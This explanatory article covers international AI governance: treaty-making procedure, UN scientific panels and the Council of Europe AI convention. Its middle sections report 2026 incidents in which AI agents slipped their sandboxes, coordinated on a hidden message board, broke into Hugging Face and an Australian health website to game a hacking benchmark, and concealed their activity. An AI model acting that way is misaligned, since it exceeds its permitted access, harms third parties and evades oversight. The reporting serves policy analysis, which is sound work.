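# International proposals for a treaty or study on the risks of AI

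## How states make an agreement on AI, and what prompted the proposals of 2026

International agreements on artificial intelligence are the rules, promises and institutions through which states try to deal with effects of AI that no state can manage within its own borders. The only treaty so far on AI in general is a convention that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024. There are many more proposals for further treaties, new agencies and official inquiries. Interest in them has risen steeply. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's debate of September 2026. Five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

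### What states can agree to

The title of an international text settles little. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that titles normally have no overriding legal effect, and that a text is a treaty only if its parties intended to create legal rights and duties. The Joint Declaration of 1984 between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. The Rio Declaration of 1992, on environment and development, only states aspirations. Five kinds of instrument matter for AI:

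- A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds those that ratify it under international law. It can oblige them to change their laws, admit inspectors or give up a technology. It cannot oblige a state that stays out.
- A framework convention is a treaty that sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. It can oblige its parties to cooperate and report, but it seldom holds them to a number or a deadline.
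- A protocol, in this sense, is a later treaty that adds specific duties to a framework convention. It cannot oblige a party to the convention that declines to ratify the protocol as well.
- A political declaration is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty. It can cost a government its reputation if the government ignores it, and nothing more.
- An international institution is a standing body that states create by treaty or resolution. It can oblige them only as far as its founding text allows. The UN Security Council can issue binding decisions; the General Assembly can, on most matters, only recommend.

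The usual model for the framework approach is the agreements on the ozone layer. States agreed on general objectives in a convention in 1985 and added specific obligations on ozone-depleting substances two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. This approach is attractive for AI because governments could join a treaty before they agree on any technical limit. The risk is that they never adopt the protocols, which would leave a treaty with few duties.

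### From a proposal to a binding rule

An idea usually goes through eight steps before it becomes a rule in force. Much depends on whether the forum decides by majority vote or by consensus, where a decision passes only if no state formally objects.

| Step | Who decides | What one state can block under consensus | What one state can block under majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Any government, alone or with others | Nothing | Nothing |
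| Study | The body that commissions it | The commission itself | Nothing without allies |
| Negotiating mandate | The members of the chosen forum | Talks in that forum, though others may start them elsewhere | Nothing without allies |
| Negotiation | The delegations taking part | Any clause | Nothing without allies |
| Adoption of the text | The conference, or an organ of the organisation | The whole text | Nothing, unless more than a third of the votes join it where the rule is two thirds |
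| Signature | Each government for itself | Its own signature | Its own signature |
| Ratification | Each state under its own constitution, often with a vote in parliament | Its own membership | Its own membership |
| Entry into force | The text sets the threshold, and ratifying states meet it | Nothing, unless the text requires that state by name | Nothing, unless the text requires that state by name |

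When a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not yet bind the state, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. But a state that has signed must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

The whole sequence can be slow. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, spent years drafting the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which contains the general rules for treaties between states. In December 1966, the UN General Assembly mandated a conference. Delegates met in Vienna in 1968 and 1969, adopted the text on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day. It entered into force on 27 January 1980, after 35 states had joined and thirteen years after the General Assembly's mandate.

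Under that convention's default rule, all the states that draw up a treaty text must consent to its adoption. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. States therefore argue early about where to negotiate, because the forum often determines the voting rule. Consensus keeps powerful states in the negotiations but lets any of them block the text. Majority voting prevents this, but may produce a treaty without the states whose conduct matters most. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which is now in force, but no state that possesses such weapons has joined. A treaty's own terms can also let individual states block it after adoption. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and several have not ratified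 it. Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so any treaty on the most capable models faces the same risk that the states that matter most will block it or stay out.

### The risks in question

Proposals differ in the risks they are meant to prevent. One group of risks is misuse, in which people use AI to break into computer systems or make biological weapons. France argued in the Security Council in September 2026 that AI makes dual-use expertise, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

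*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer dependably steer an AI system that acts on its own, keep it within limits or shut it down. This can happen without a malicious user. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence but do not make rules, and its mandate excludes military AI. Separate negotiations cover military uses, which range from weapons that choose their own targets to AI in the command of nuclear forces.

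Harm to rights includes mass surveillance and unfair automated decisions about jobs, benefits or policing. The last group is economic disruption. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in summer 2026, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, warned that AI can displace workers, widen inequality and leave communities dependent on systems that others built without them in mind.

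### The break-in at Hugging Face

A cyberattack that no human had ordered made loss of control over AI a higher diplomatic priority. Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it reported an intrusion by AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out long tasks through software tools with little supervision. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a swarm of agents that moved through several of its internal clusters over a weekend and left more than 17,000 recorded events. The company found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose AI was responsible. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack data because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from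 an attacker, so staff used GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model, on their own machines.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. Several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken in while the company was testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The statement described the models as fixated on a narrow test goal. OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It is less reassuring because it traces the trouble back to May.

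OpenAI was then training new research models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that had no internet access for many tasks but could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. On 12 May an agent left a note on that server asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent found a way to reach the internet through the same server. The notes grew into a message board, where agents exchanged methods and results even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the traffic brought the server down, and security staff repaired and rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board. The leaders in charge of the repair did not know what the board was, and the tests resumed.

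By 8 July the agents had a new board and a new route to the internet. They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Stuck agents began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. The next day agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several clusters. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and took over a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led investigators to the activity, and a day later they connected it to the break-in.

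In the reasoning text that OpenAI published, one agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another paused over running code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted the word "GO". Some declined to take part. The attack gained the agents nothing. Most already had the right answer, but kept going because they inferred from a public paper that the grader also checked the method, which OpenAI's version did not do.

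Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, says the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) qualifies talk of an "escape" by noting that the agents did not copy themselves out. Their weights, the numbers that make up a model, kept running on OpenAI's computers, where the company could shut them down.

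### Whose failure it was

The Scientific Panel examined the incident in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, released on 21 September as heads of government gathered in New York. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel accepted that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. On its page for the brief, the Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations.

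In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel's brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelines the ordinary remedy of holding the company liable.

OpenAI's own findings give them considerable support. In later tests, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software controls used in the public ChatGPT. Monitoring that the company already used elsewhere would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more frequent during training, which weak security does not explain. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported.

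The dispute affects the case for a treaty. National liability law might be enough if the fault lay in one company's precautions. But if common training methods produce such behaviour, developers in every country have the problem, and a state with strict rules at home is still exposed to agents from abroad. The evidence so far fits a mixture of the two explanations. The Panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, the UN's term for threats that states respond to together.

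OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused some training of models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the incident led in the United States to questions from Congress, an industry pledge and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

### The disclosures of September

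Further cases then came out, and governments learned of them late. In early September, OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had also hijacked a wiki, but only after Reuters had reported it. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees had known for weeks and described pressure from executives to keep quiet; OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. The company argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

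In the Australian case, the injured party was a national government. On 23 September, in New York for the General Assembly, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) dates the intrusion to 18 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, in an email to a department's generic address.

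The direct harm was small. The government said that the agent had accessed no personal information, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, according to *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive". He was concerned that the agent had got past the barrier without being asked to, after the site had denied it information. He said it was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the Australian government's systems. Albanese opened an inquiry, which will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies noticed nothing.

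### The main proposals and meetings to the end of September 2026

- September 2024: the Council of Europe opens its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature.
- July 2025: China proposes a world organization for cooperation on AI.
- 26 August 2025: the UN General Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of all member states that negotiates no treaty.
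- 6–7 July 2026: the United Nations holds the first Global Dialogue in Geneva.
- 21 September 2026: 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopt the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a declaration that AI must stay under human control, as Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, records.
- 22 September 2026: Secretary-General António Guterres calls for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Donald Trump rejects any international scheme to govern it.
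- 23 September 2026: the Security Council holds its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, where company heads ask for common testing standards.
- Late September 2026: the United States and China reach what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents.
- Late September 2026: ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin in November.

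## Studies that come before or beside a treaty

Governments usually commission a study before they open treaty talks on a new technology. On AI, they have commissioned feasibility studies and assessments. A feasibility study is an official inquiry into whether a new legal instrument is needed and what it could contain, so it can lead straight to a negotiation. An assessment collects the scientific evidence and leaves the rules to governments. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, produced a feasibility study in 2019, and the Council of Europe produced one in 2020 before it drafted its convention. The UN's Scientific Panel writes assessments. The Secretary-General's reports on autonomous weapons and military AI mostly gather the views of states, so they fit neither category well.

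### UNESCO's study and the Recommendation of 2021

Before UNESCO can draft a standard for its members, its Executive Board must receive a preliminary study of the technical and legal aspects. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, then decides whether to go ahead and in what form. For AI, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology did the groundwork in a study it completed with outside specialists in February 2019.

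UNESCO could have chosen a binding convention, a non-binding declaration of principles, or a non-binding recommendation, which also asks members to adapt their laws and practices and to report on what they have done. The commission's working group concentrated on the non-binding forms and preferred a recommendation because it could give governments more concrete guidance. The General Conference agreed in November 2019. A group of 24 experts wrote a draft the next year, government negotiators revised it, and the 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. The United States was not among them because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018.

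The process took less than three years, which is fast for a text with so many parties. The tradeoff was that the text is not legally binding. One sentence rules out the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and governments with extensive surveillance programmes could accept it because a breach has no legal consequence. The Recommendation has had its clearest effect through technical help. UNESCO developed a method for judging how prepared a country is to govern AI, and dozens of governments have used it. It is much harder to establish whether the text has changed what states or companies do with AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument in its first report and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured.

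### The Advisory Body and the 118 countries

UNESCO began its study under a procedure set by its member states, whereas Secretary-General António Guterres initiated the UN's next inquiry. In October 2023 he appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and asked it how the world should govern the technology. Carme Artigas, then a Spanish minister of state, and James Manyika, an executive at Google, chaired the body, which published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024.

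The Advisory Body's interim report ranked possible tasks for an international system by difficulty, with scientific assessment at the easy end and binding rules with accountability at the hard end. The body's final recommendations did not include a treaty and were mostly for easier tasks: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a network for building skills, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

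The best-known figure in the report is 118, the number of countries that had neither endorsed nor taken part in any of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. The Advisory Body looked at the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, the drafting of the Council of Europe convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. It did not count membership of the European Union or the African Union as taking part. Seven countries, all of them in the G7, appeared in every initiative. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) notes that almost all of the 118 are in the Global South. The Scientific Panel's first report also gives the figure of 118 but credits it to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which repeated it in 2025.

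The count is sound, but it measures something narrower than speakers often suggest. The G7 and the G20 are closed groups, so states outside them had no chance to endorse their texts. The sample also left out the UN itself, and with it the UNESCO Recommendation, which nearly all of the 118 countries had adopted. These countries had agreed to principles on AI but had little part in the smaller groups where the countries that build AI talk to one another.

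The Advisory Body also discussed an international agency for AI but decided against recommending one at that time. It thought states might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It then preferred light arrangements that could start quickly and adapt as the technology changed. It set no threshold for "more serious", so supporters and opponents of an agency can now both cite the same text when they argue over whether the events of 2026 have met the condition.

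States followed part of the report's advice within days. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, in which it decided to create the scientific panel and the dialogue that became the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Mills observes that the General Assembly has not acted on the fund, and nearly two years after the report the Scientific Panel still described it as a proposal.

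### How the Scientific Panel came about

Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Scientific Panel the direct product of the Advisory Body's recommendation. Governments still needed eleven months to agree on how the panel should work, which they did in the UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). According to the Assembly's record, the resolution passed without a vote on 26 August 2025.

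The resolution provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They synthesise existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and add thematic briefs when they see a need. The resolution gives them no power to demand documents from a company or a government. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot be members. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

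The Secretary-General had to publish an open call with criteria and then propose a complete list of members. More than 2,600 people applied, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN's digital office reviewed the applicants. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution requires the UN to publish donations to the Panel but not the members' disclosures, which is odd given that the members include an executive of Google DeepMind.

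The General Assembly took up the list on 12 February 2026, and the agreement of the previous August broke down. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The list passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and asked the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. China wanted the Panel to prioritise help for developing countries.

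Despite the American vote, two Americans serve on the Panel. It also has two Chinese members, and the resolution allows no more than two from any country. As UN experts on mission, all members have promised to take no instructions from any government.

The Panel's future is not assured. It relies on voluntary contributions, and in its first report it thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund. The General Assembly may reconsider the arrangement at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, about halfway through the Panel members' term.

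### The first report and the brief on misaligned agents

The Panel's members first met in March 2026 and finished a report in about three months, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. On 19 June the General Assembly held an informal briefing on the Panel's work, and the United Nations has published a transcript. The report appeared at the start of July, a few days before the Global Dialogue in Geneva. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) takes its title from the Secretary-General's words greeting the report.

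The Panel's central finding is that AI is advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern it. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, so a good result may be weak evidence of how they behave in use. The Panel knew of no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also found that power over the technology is concentrated. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Private firms produced 91% of that year's notable models.

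The report is more cautious about effects on society. The Panel cited an American study that found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. It also cited Danish data showing almost no effect, and concluded that research does not yet show what AI will do to labour markets. The Panel was similarly unsure how much AI helps terrorists or criminals who want biological weapons. Studies indicate that making these weapons now takes less expertise, but the size of the danger remains poorly understood.

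The members describe the text as a broad consensus that no single member has to endorse in full. They mostly kept to their mandate, and came closest to giving advice when they called a UN platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between AI developers, states and scientists. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, says the co-chairs see the report as a common baseline for governments, including the many with no AI industry of their own.

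In its thematic brief of 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. The Panel separated what happened from what more capable agents might do later, and asked what the event reveals about training. It had no inside access, and relied on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its most useful point for treaty-makers, made on its web page for the brief, is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. This supports sharing incident reports across borders, whatever one thinks of the larger dangers. The Panel also described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage risk. One member, Qinghua Lu, warned in the Panel's press release that such practices may not be enough for agents that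 are harder to monitor.

Tucker and colleagues, who want the company held liable, also object to how the brief describes AI agents. The Panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but then writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the good of their group. The criticism of the wording is fair, since a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of a motive. It matters less for policy, because a safeguard has to stop an agent from breaking into a server whether or not the agent has anything like an intention.

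The critics concede that the brief discusses liability. The Panel called civil liability an established way to make those responsible bear some of the cost. It then raised three difficulties: proving what caused the harm, defining reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one firm to pay. These don't make liability useless, but the last suggests why a government might want something in addition to it.

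### The International AI Safety Report

When the Panel started work, governments already had an assessment of this kind. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, they backed a shared report on the science of AI safety, now called the *International AI Safety Report*, and Britain asked Bengio to lead it. The 30 nations invited to the summit, the EU, the OECD and the UN can nominate members of an advisory panel, who advise the chair on the report's content but do not write it. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the second edition, according to the announcement on PR Newswire (2026). This edition makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Government's page *International AI safety report 2026* notes.

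That edition came out on 3 February 2026, nine days before the General Assembly appointed the Panel. It found that general-purpose AI had continued to improve rapidly, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous work, and that attackers were already using it against computer systems. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The edition also reported that some models behave differently when they detect a test, a finding that the Panel took up five months later.

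The two efforts also share a leader, Bengio, and the Panel cites the Safety Report for one of its main ideas, the "evidence dilemma", which is that governments may act too late if they wait for firm evidence or choose badly if they act early. The shared leadership makes the reports easier to compare, but it also means that a government that distrusts one has little reason to trust the other.

The Panel, however, has a wider scope than the Safety Report, covering education, farming, health and the thousands of languages that AI serves badly, all subjects on which many developing countries want help. It also has a mandate from the General Assembly, whereas the Safety Report grew out of a summit to which most countries were not invited. The Safety Report is probably more useful for a treaty on the most capable models, because the whole document can be about them, but the Panel has better standing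 for a treaty that needs votes from 193 states.

### The comparison with the climate panel

Supporters of the Scientific Panel often compare it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up in 1988. Both describe their work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. Their procedures differ most in the role governments play in the text.

| | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | Climate panel |
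|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | The chair leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | Governments and observer bodies nominate them; an elected bureau selects them |
| Who settles the wording | The 40 members | The chair and the writers | Scientists settle the chapters; governments approve the summary line by line |
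| How often | Every year, with briefs in between | About once a year, with short updates | Every five to seven years |
| What it covers | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Climate science, impacts and responses |

At the climate panel, delegates and scientists go through the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence until no government objects. The scientists can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters. A government that has accepted the summary cannot easily dispute its findings in treaty talks. This benefit appeared early, when states began to negotiate a framework convention on climate change in 1991, a year after the panel's first assessment, and adopted it in 1992.

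Approval takes several rounds of written comments, then final sessions that can last a week or two. Governments sometimes also remove content. In 2014 they removed from one summary the figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some governments feared the grouping would count against them in the coming negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report, which most ministers do not read.

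The AI Panel's reports do not need government approval. Its members had full discretion over their first report, which carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN or any government. This freedom made a three-month schedule possible, but it also means that a state can ignore the findings without contradicting anything it has signed. Adding approval now would probably do more harm than good. The United States opposes the Panel's existence, and if approval required consensus, it could strike out any sentence on loss of control or reject the whole summary. China could do the same to passages on surveillance. A joint American and Chinese endorsement would greatly help a treaty, but both governments would have to want the treaty first.

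It is also hard for a yearly report to keep up with AI. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times as long between annual reports. In a harsher example, the break-in at Hugging Face came less than two weeks after the report, in the summer of 2026.

Briefs suit such cases better. The Safety Report's team reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when it issued two short updates between editions. The Panel's brief on the incident came out 26 days after OpenAI's full account. But publishing faster does not solve the problem of access. The Panel could publish quickly because two companies, one of them the victim, had described the incident in detail. If both had kept quiet, the Panel would have had nothing to assess and no power to ask for details.

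### The dispute over alarm

On the day the Panel released its brief, several of its members criticised the way some AI researchers talk about the danger. The Straits Times and Hürriyet Daily News both ran the Agence France-Presse report under the headline "UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks". The Hürriyet version quotes Joëlle Barral, the Google DeepMind executive on the Panel, who urged scientists to work out what they know and what they do not, and said "investing in fear is not that helpful".

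Barral was responding to people who had left AI companies. Chen (2026), in *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*, a Chinese account of the event, mentions a researcher who had recently resigned from Anthropic. He had said earlier that month that the people developing AI believe it will wipe out humanity before 2030. An engineer who left Google DeepMind in July had suggested that it might be too late to prevent extinction. Ressa joined the criticism, saying that people had long treated AI either as the end of everything or as nothing to worry about, and that the truth was more complicated.

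The Panel's own publications do not support reading this as reassurance. Its July report had warned that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", a warning Reuters put in its headline, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Secretary-General had gone further days before the General Assembly opened, naming runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", beside the climate crisis and inequality.

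Bengio's reply in effect distinguished between what scientists know about the risks from evidence and what they can only reasonably infer from that evidence, where experts disagree. Scientists know that agents broke out of a test and hid what they were doing, but they can only infer a risk of human extinction.

This distinction is sound, and it counts against confident forecasts in both directions. A researcher who gives a date for extinction goes beyond the evidence. So did Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, when he told CBS that the chance of the world ending in 2030 was 0%. Barral's advice to study the unknown is good science, but it leaves open what a government should do before the studies are finished. The Panel declined to treat uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable, and states routinely prepare for dangers whose probability nobody can calculate.

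Tucker and colleagues would leave catastrophe out of the argument because they think corporate misconduct is reason enough to act. That may be enough to justify national law, but a treaty is harder to justify because each state must accept limits on its own companies and trust its rivals to keep them too. Few governments would do that over a single break-in with little lasting damage, so the case for a treaty on the most capable models depends heavily on risks that experts can so far only infer.

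## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The only treaty on AI in general is a framework convention about its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and states concluded it without first agreeing on whether AI might cause a catastrophe. The Council of Europe, which drew it up, is a human rights organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 and separate from the European Union. The convention mainly concerns harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unfair automated decisions. Governments took it from a feasibility study to signature, which gives some idea of how long such a treaty takes and what governments concede along the way. More than two years after it opened for signature, the convention is still not in force.

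### From mandate to signature

The process began when the Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, asked an ad hoc committee (CAHAI) to consult widely and examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain, as *The Council of Europe's Feasibility Study on AI* recounts. More than 200 members, participants and observers met online in December 2020 to discuss the resulting feasibility study, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020).

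The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020) gave the ministers a choice of legal forms. They could update existing treaties, such as by adding a protocol on AI to the European Convention on Human Rights or revising the conventions on cybercrime and data protection. They could also write a new binding treaty, as Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework* explains. A new treaty could admit non-members such as the United States or Japan, whereas a protocol to the human rights convention would have suited the Council's own members.

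After another year's work on the possible contents, the ministers asked a new committee to draft a framework convention of general principles that would also be "conducive to innovation". The Council's 46 member states negotiated with the EU and eleven other states. Seven of the eleven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the others were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. A draft of 18 December 2023 still had alternative versions of clauses in square brackets, five months before the ministers adopted the final text.

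| Stage | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | 11 September 2019 | 17 December 2020 | 15 months |
| Paper on possible elements | December 2020 | December 2021 | 12 months |
| Drafting, negotiation and adoption | December 2021 | 17 May 2024 | 29 months |
| Preparation for signature | 17 May 2024 | 5 September 2024 | Under 4 months |
| Wait for the first ratification | 5 September 2024 | 15 May 2026 | 20 months |
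| Wait for entry into force | 5 September 2024 | Still waiting in late November 2026 | Over 26 months |

The Council of Europe took five years to get from the mandate for the convention to the signing ceremony in Vilnius. UNESCO took less than three years to produce its Recommendation, which is not binding.

### What the text requires

The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) places duties on states and none directly on companies. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures that keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design to its retirement. Because of the word "maintain", a government whose laws already do this need not pass new ones. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) accepts guidance, administrative practice and court decisions as measures, and states that the drafters did not intend to create any new human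 rights. It is the best guide to what the negotiators meant, though it is not an authoritative interpretation.

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The drafters took this definition from the OECD, which had revised it in November 2023. The definition leaves out simple software that only follows rules written by people. It has no threshold for size, capability or cost, so it covers both a program that ranks job applicants and the most powerful model. Parties must adjust their measures to the severity and likelihood of harm.

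Articles 7 to 13 contain seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. The transparency article also covers identifying AI-generated content. The obligations weaken later in the list. Parties must have measures to protect privacy, but they only have to promote reliability "as appropriate", and the article on safe innovation only calls on them to allow supervised test environments.

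The articles on remedies are more concrete. If an AI system can significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that relevant information about it is documented and available to authorised bodies. Where appropriate, the people affected must get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed. They must also be able to complain to a competent authority. People dealing with an AI system should be told that it is not a human. But each party decides for itself what counts as a significant effect and when a system has "substantially informed" a decision, so two parties could treat the same welfare software differently and both comply.

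Article 16 requires parties to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must apply throughout an AI system's life and include documentation and monitoring. Where appropriate, they must also include testing before the system is first used and after significant changes. The drafters wanted a method with concrete and objective criteria, but left the choice of method to the parties.

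The committee that negotiated the convention adopted HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment), a voluntary method for assessing AI systems, in November 2024. Users first study the setting in which a system will operate and decide whether it needs a full assessment. If it does, they consult people whom the system may affect and rate each possible harm by its gravity, the number of people affected, its reversibility and its likelihood. They then plan how to prevent or reduce the harms, and repeat the assessment when the system or its setting changes. The method suits software with a known purpose, such as screening asylum claims, better than a general-purpose model whose developer cannot list all its uses in advance.

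The last paragraph of Article 16 requires each party only to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or another measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe's overview of the convention describes bans and moratoria as possible "red lines", but each party decides which uses are incompatible and could conclude that none are. The paragraph covers only uses of AI, so it does not require any party to consider stopping the development of a system.

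The convention leaves enforcement mostly to national authorities. Each party must have one or more independent bodies to oversee compliance, although the drafters accepted that such a body could sit within a government department. A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, reviews how the convention is working. Parties report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. It can recommend interpretations, propose amendments and help to settle disputes, but its recommendations are not binding, and it cannot inspect laboratories or fine governments. It has no fixed timetable for meetings. The convention gives no court the power to settle disputes between parties.

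### How a party treats private companies

The convention automatically covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, Article 3 requires each party to declare, when it signs or ratifies, which of two approaches it will take. It can apply the convention's main chapters to companies, including the principles, remedies and risk assessments, or it can take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks companies create, in a way that fits the convention's purpose.

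A party that takes the second option still has a legal duty to address those risks and to report on what it has done. It need not legislate, however, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report confirms that voluntary measures are acceptable. A government could try to meet the duty with a voluntary code of conduct for companies. It may also amend its declaration at any time, and the article does not prevent it from switching from the stricter option to the looser one.

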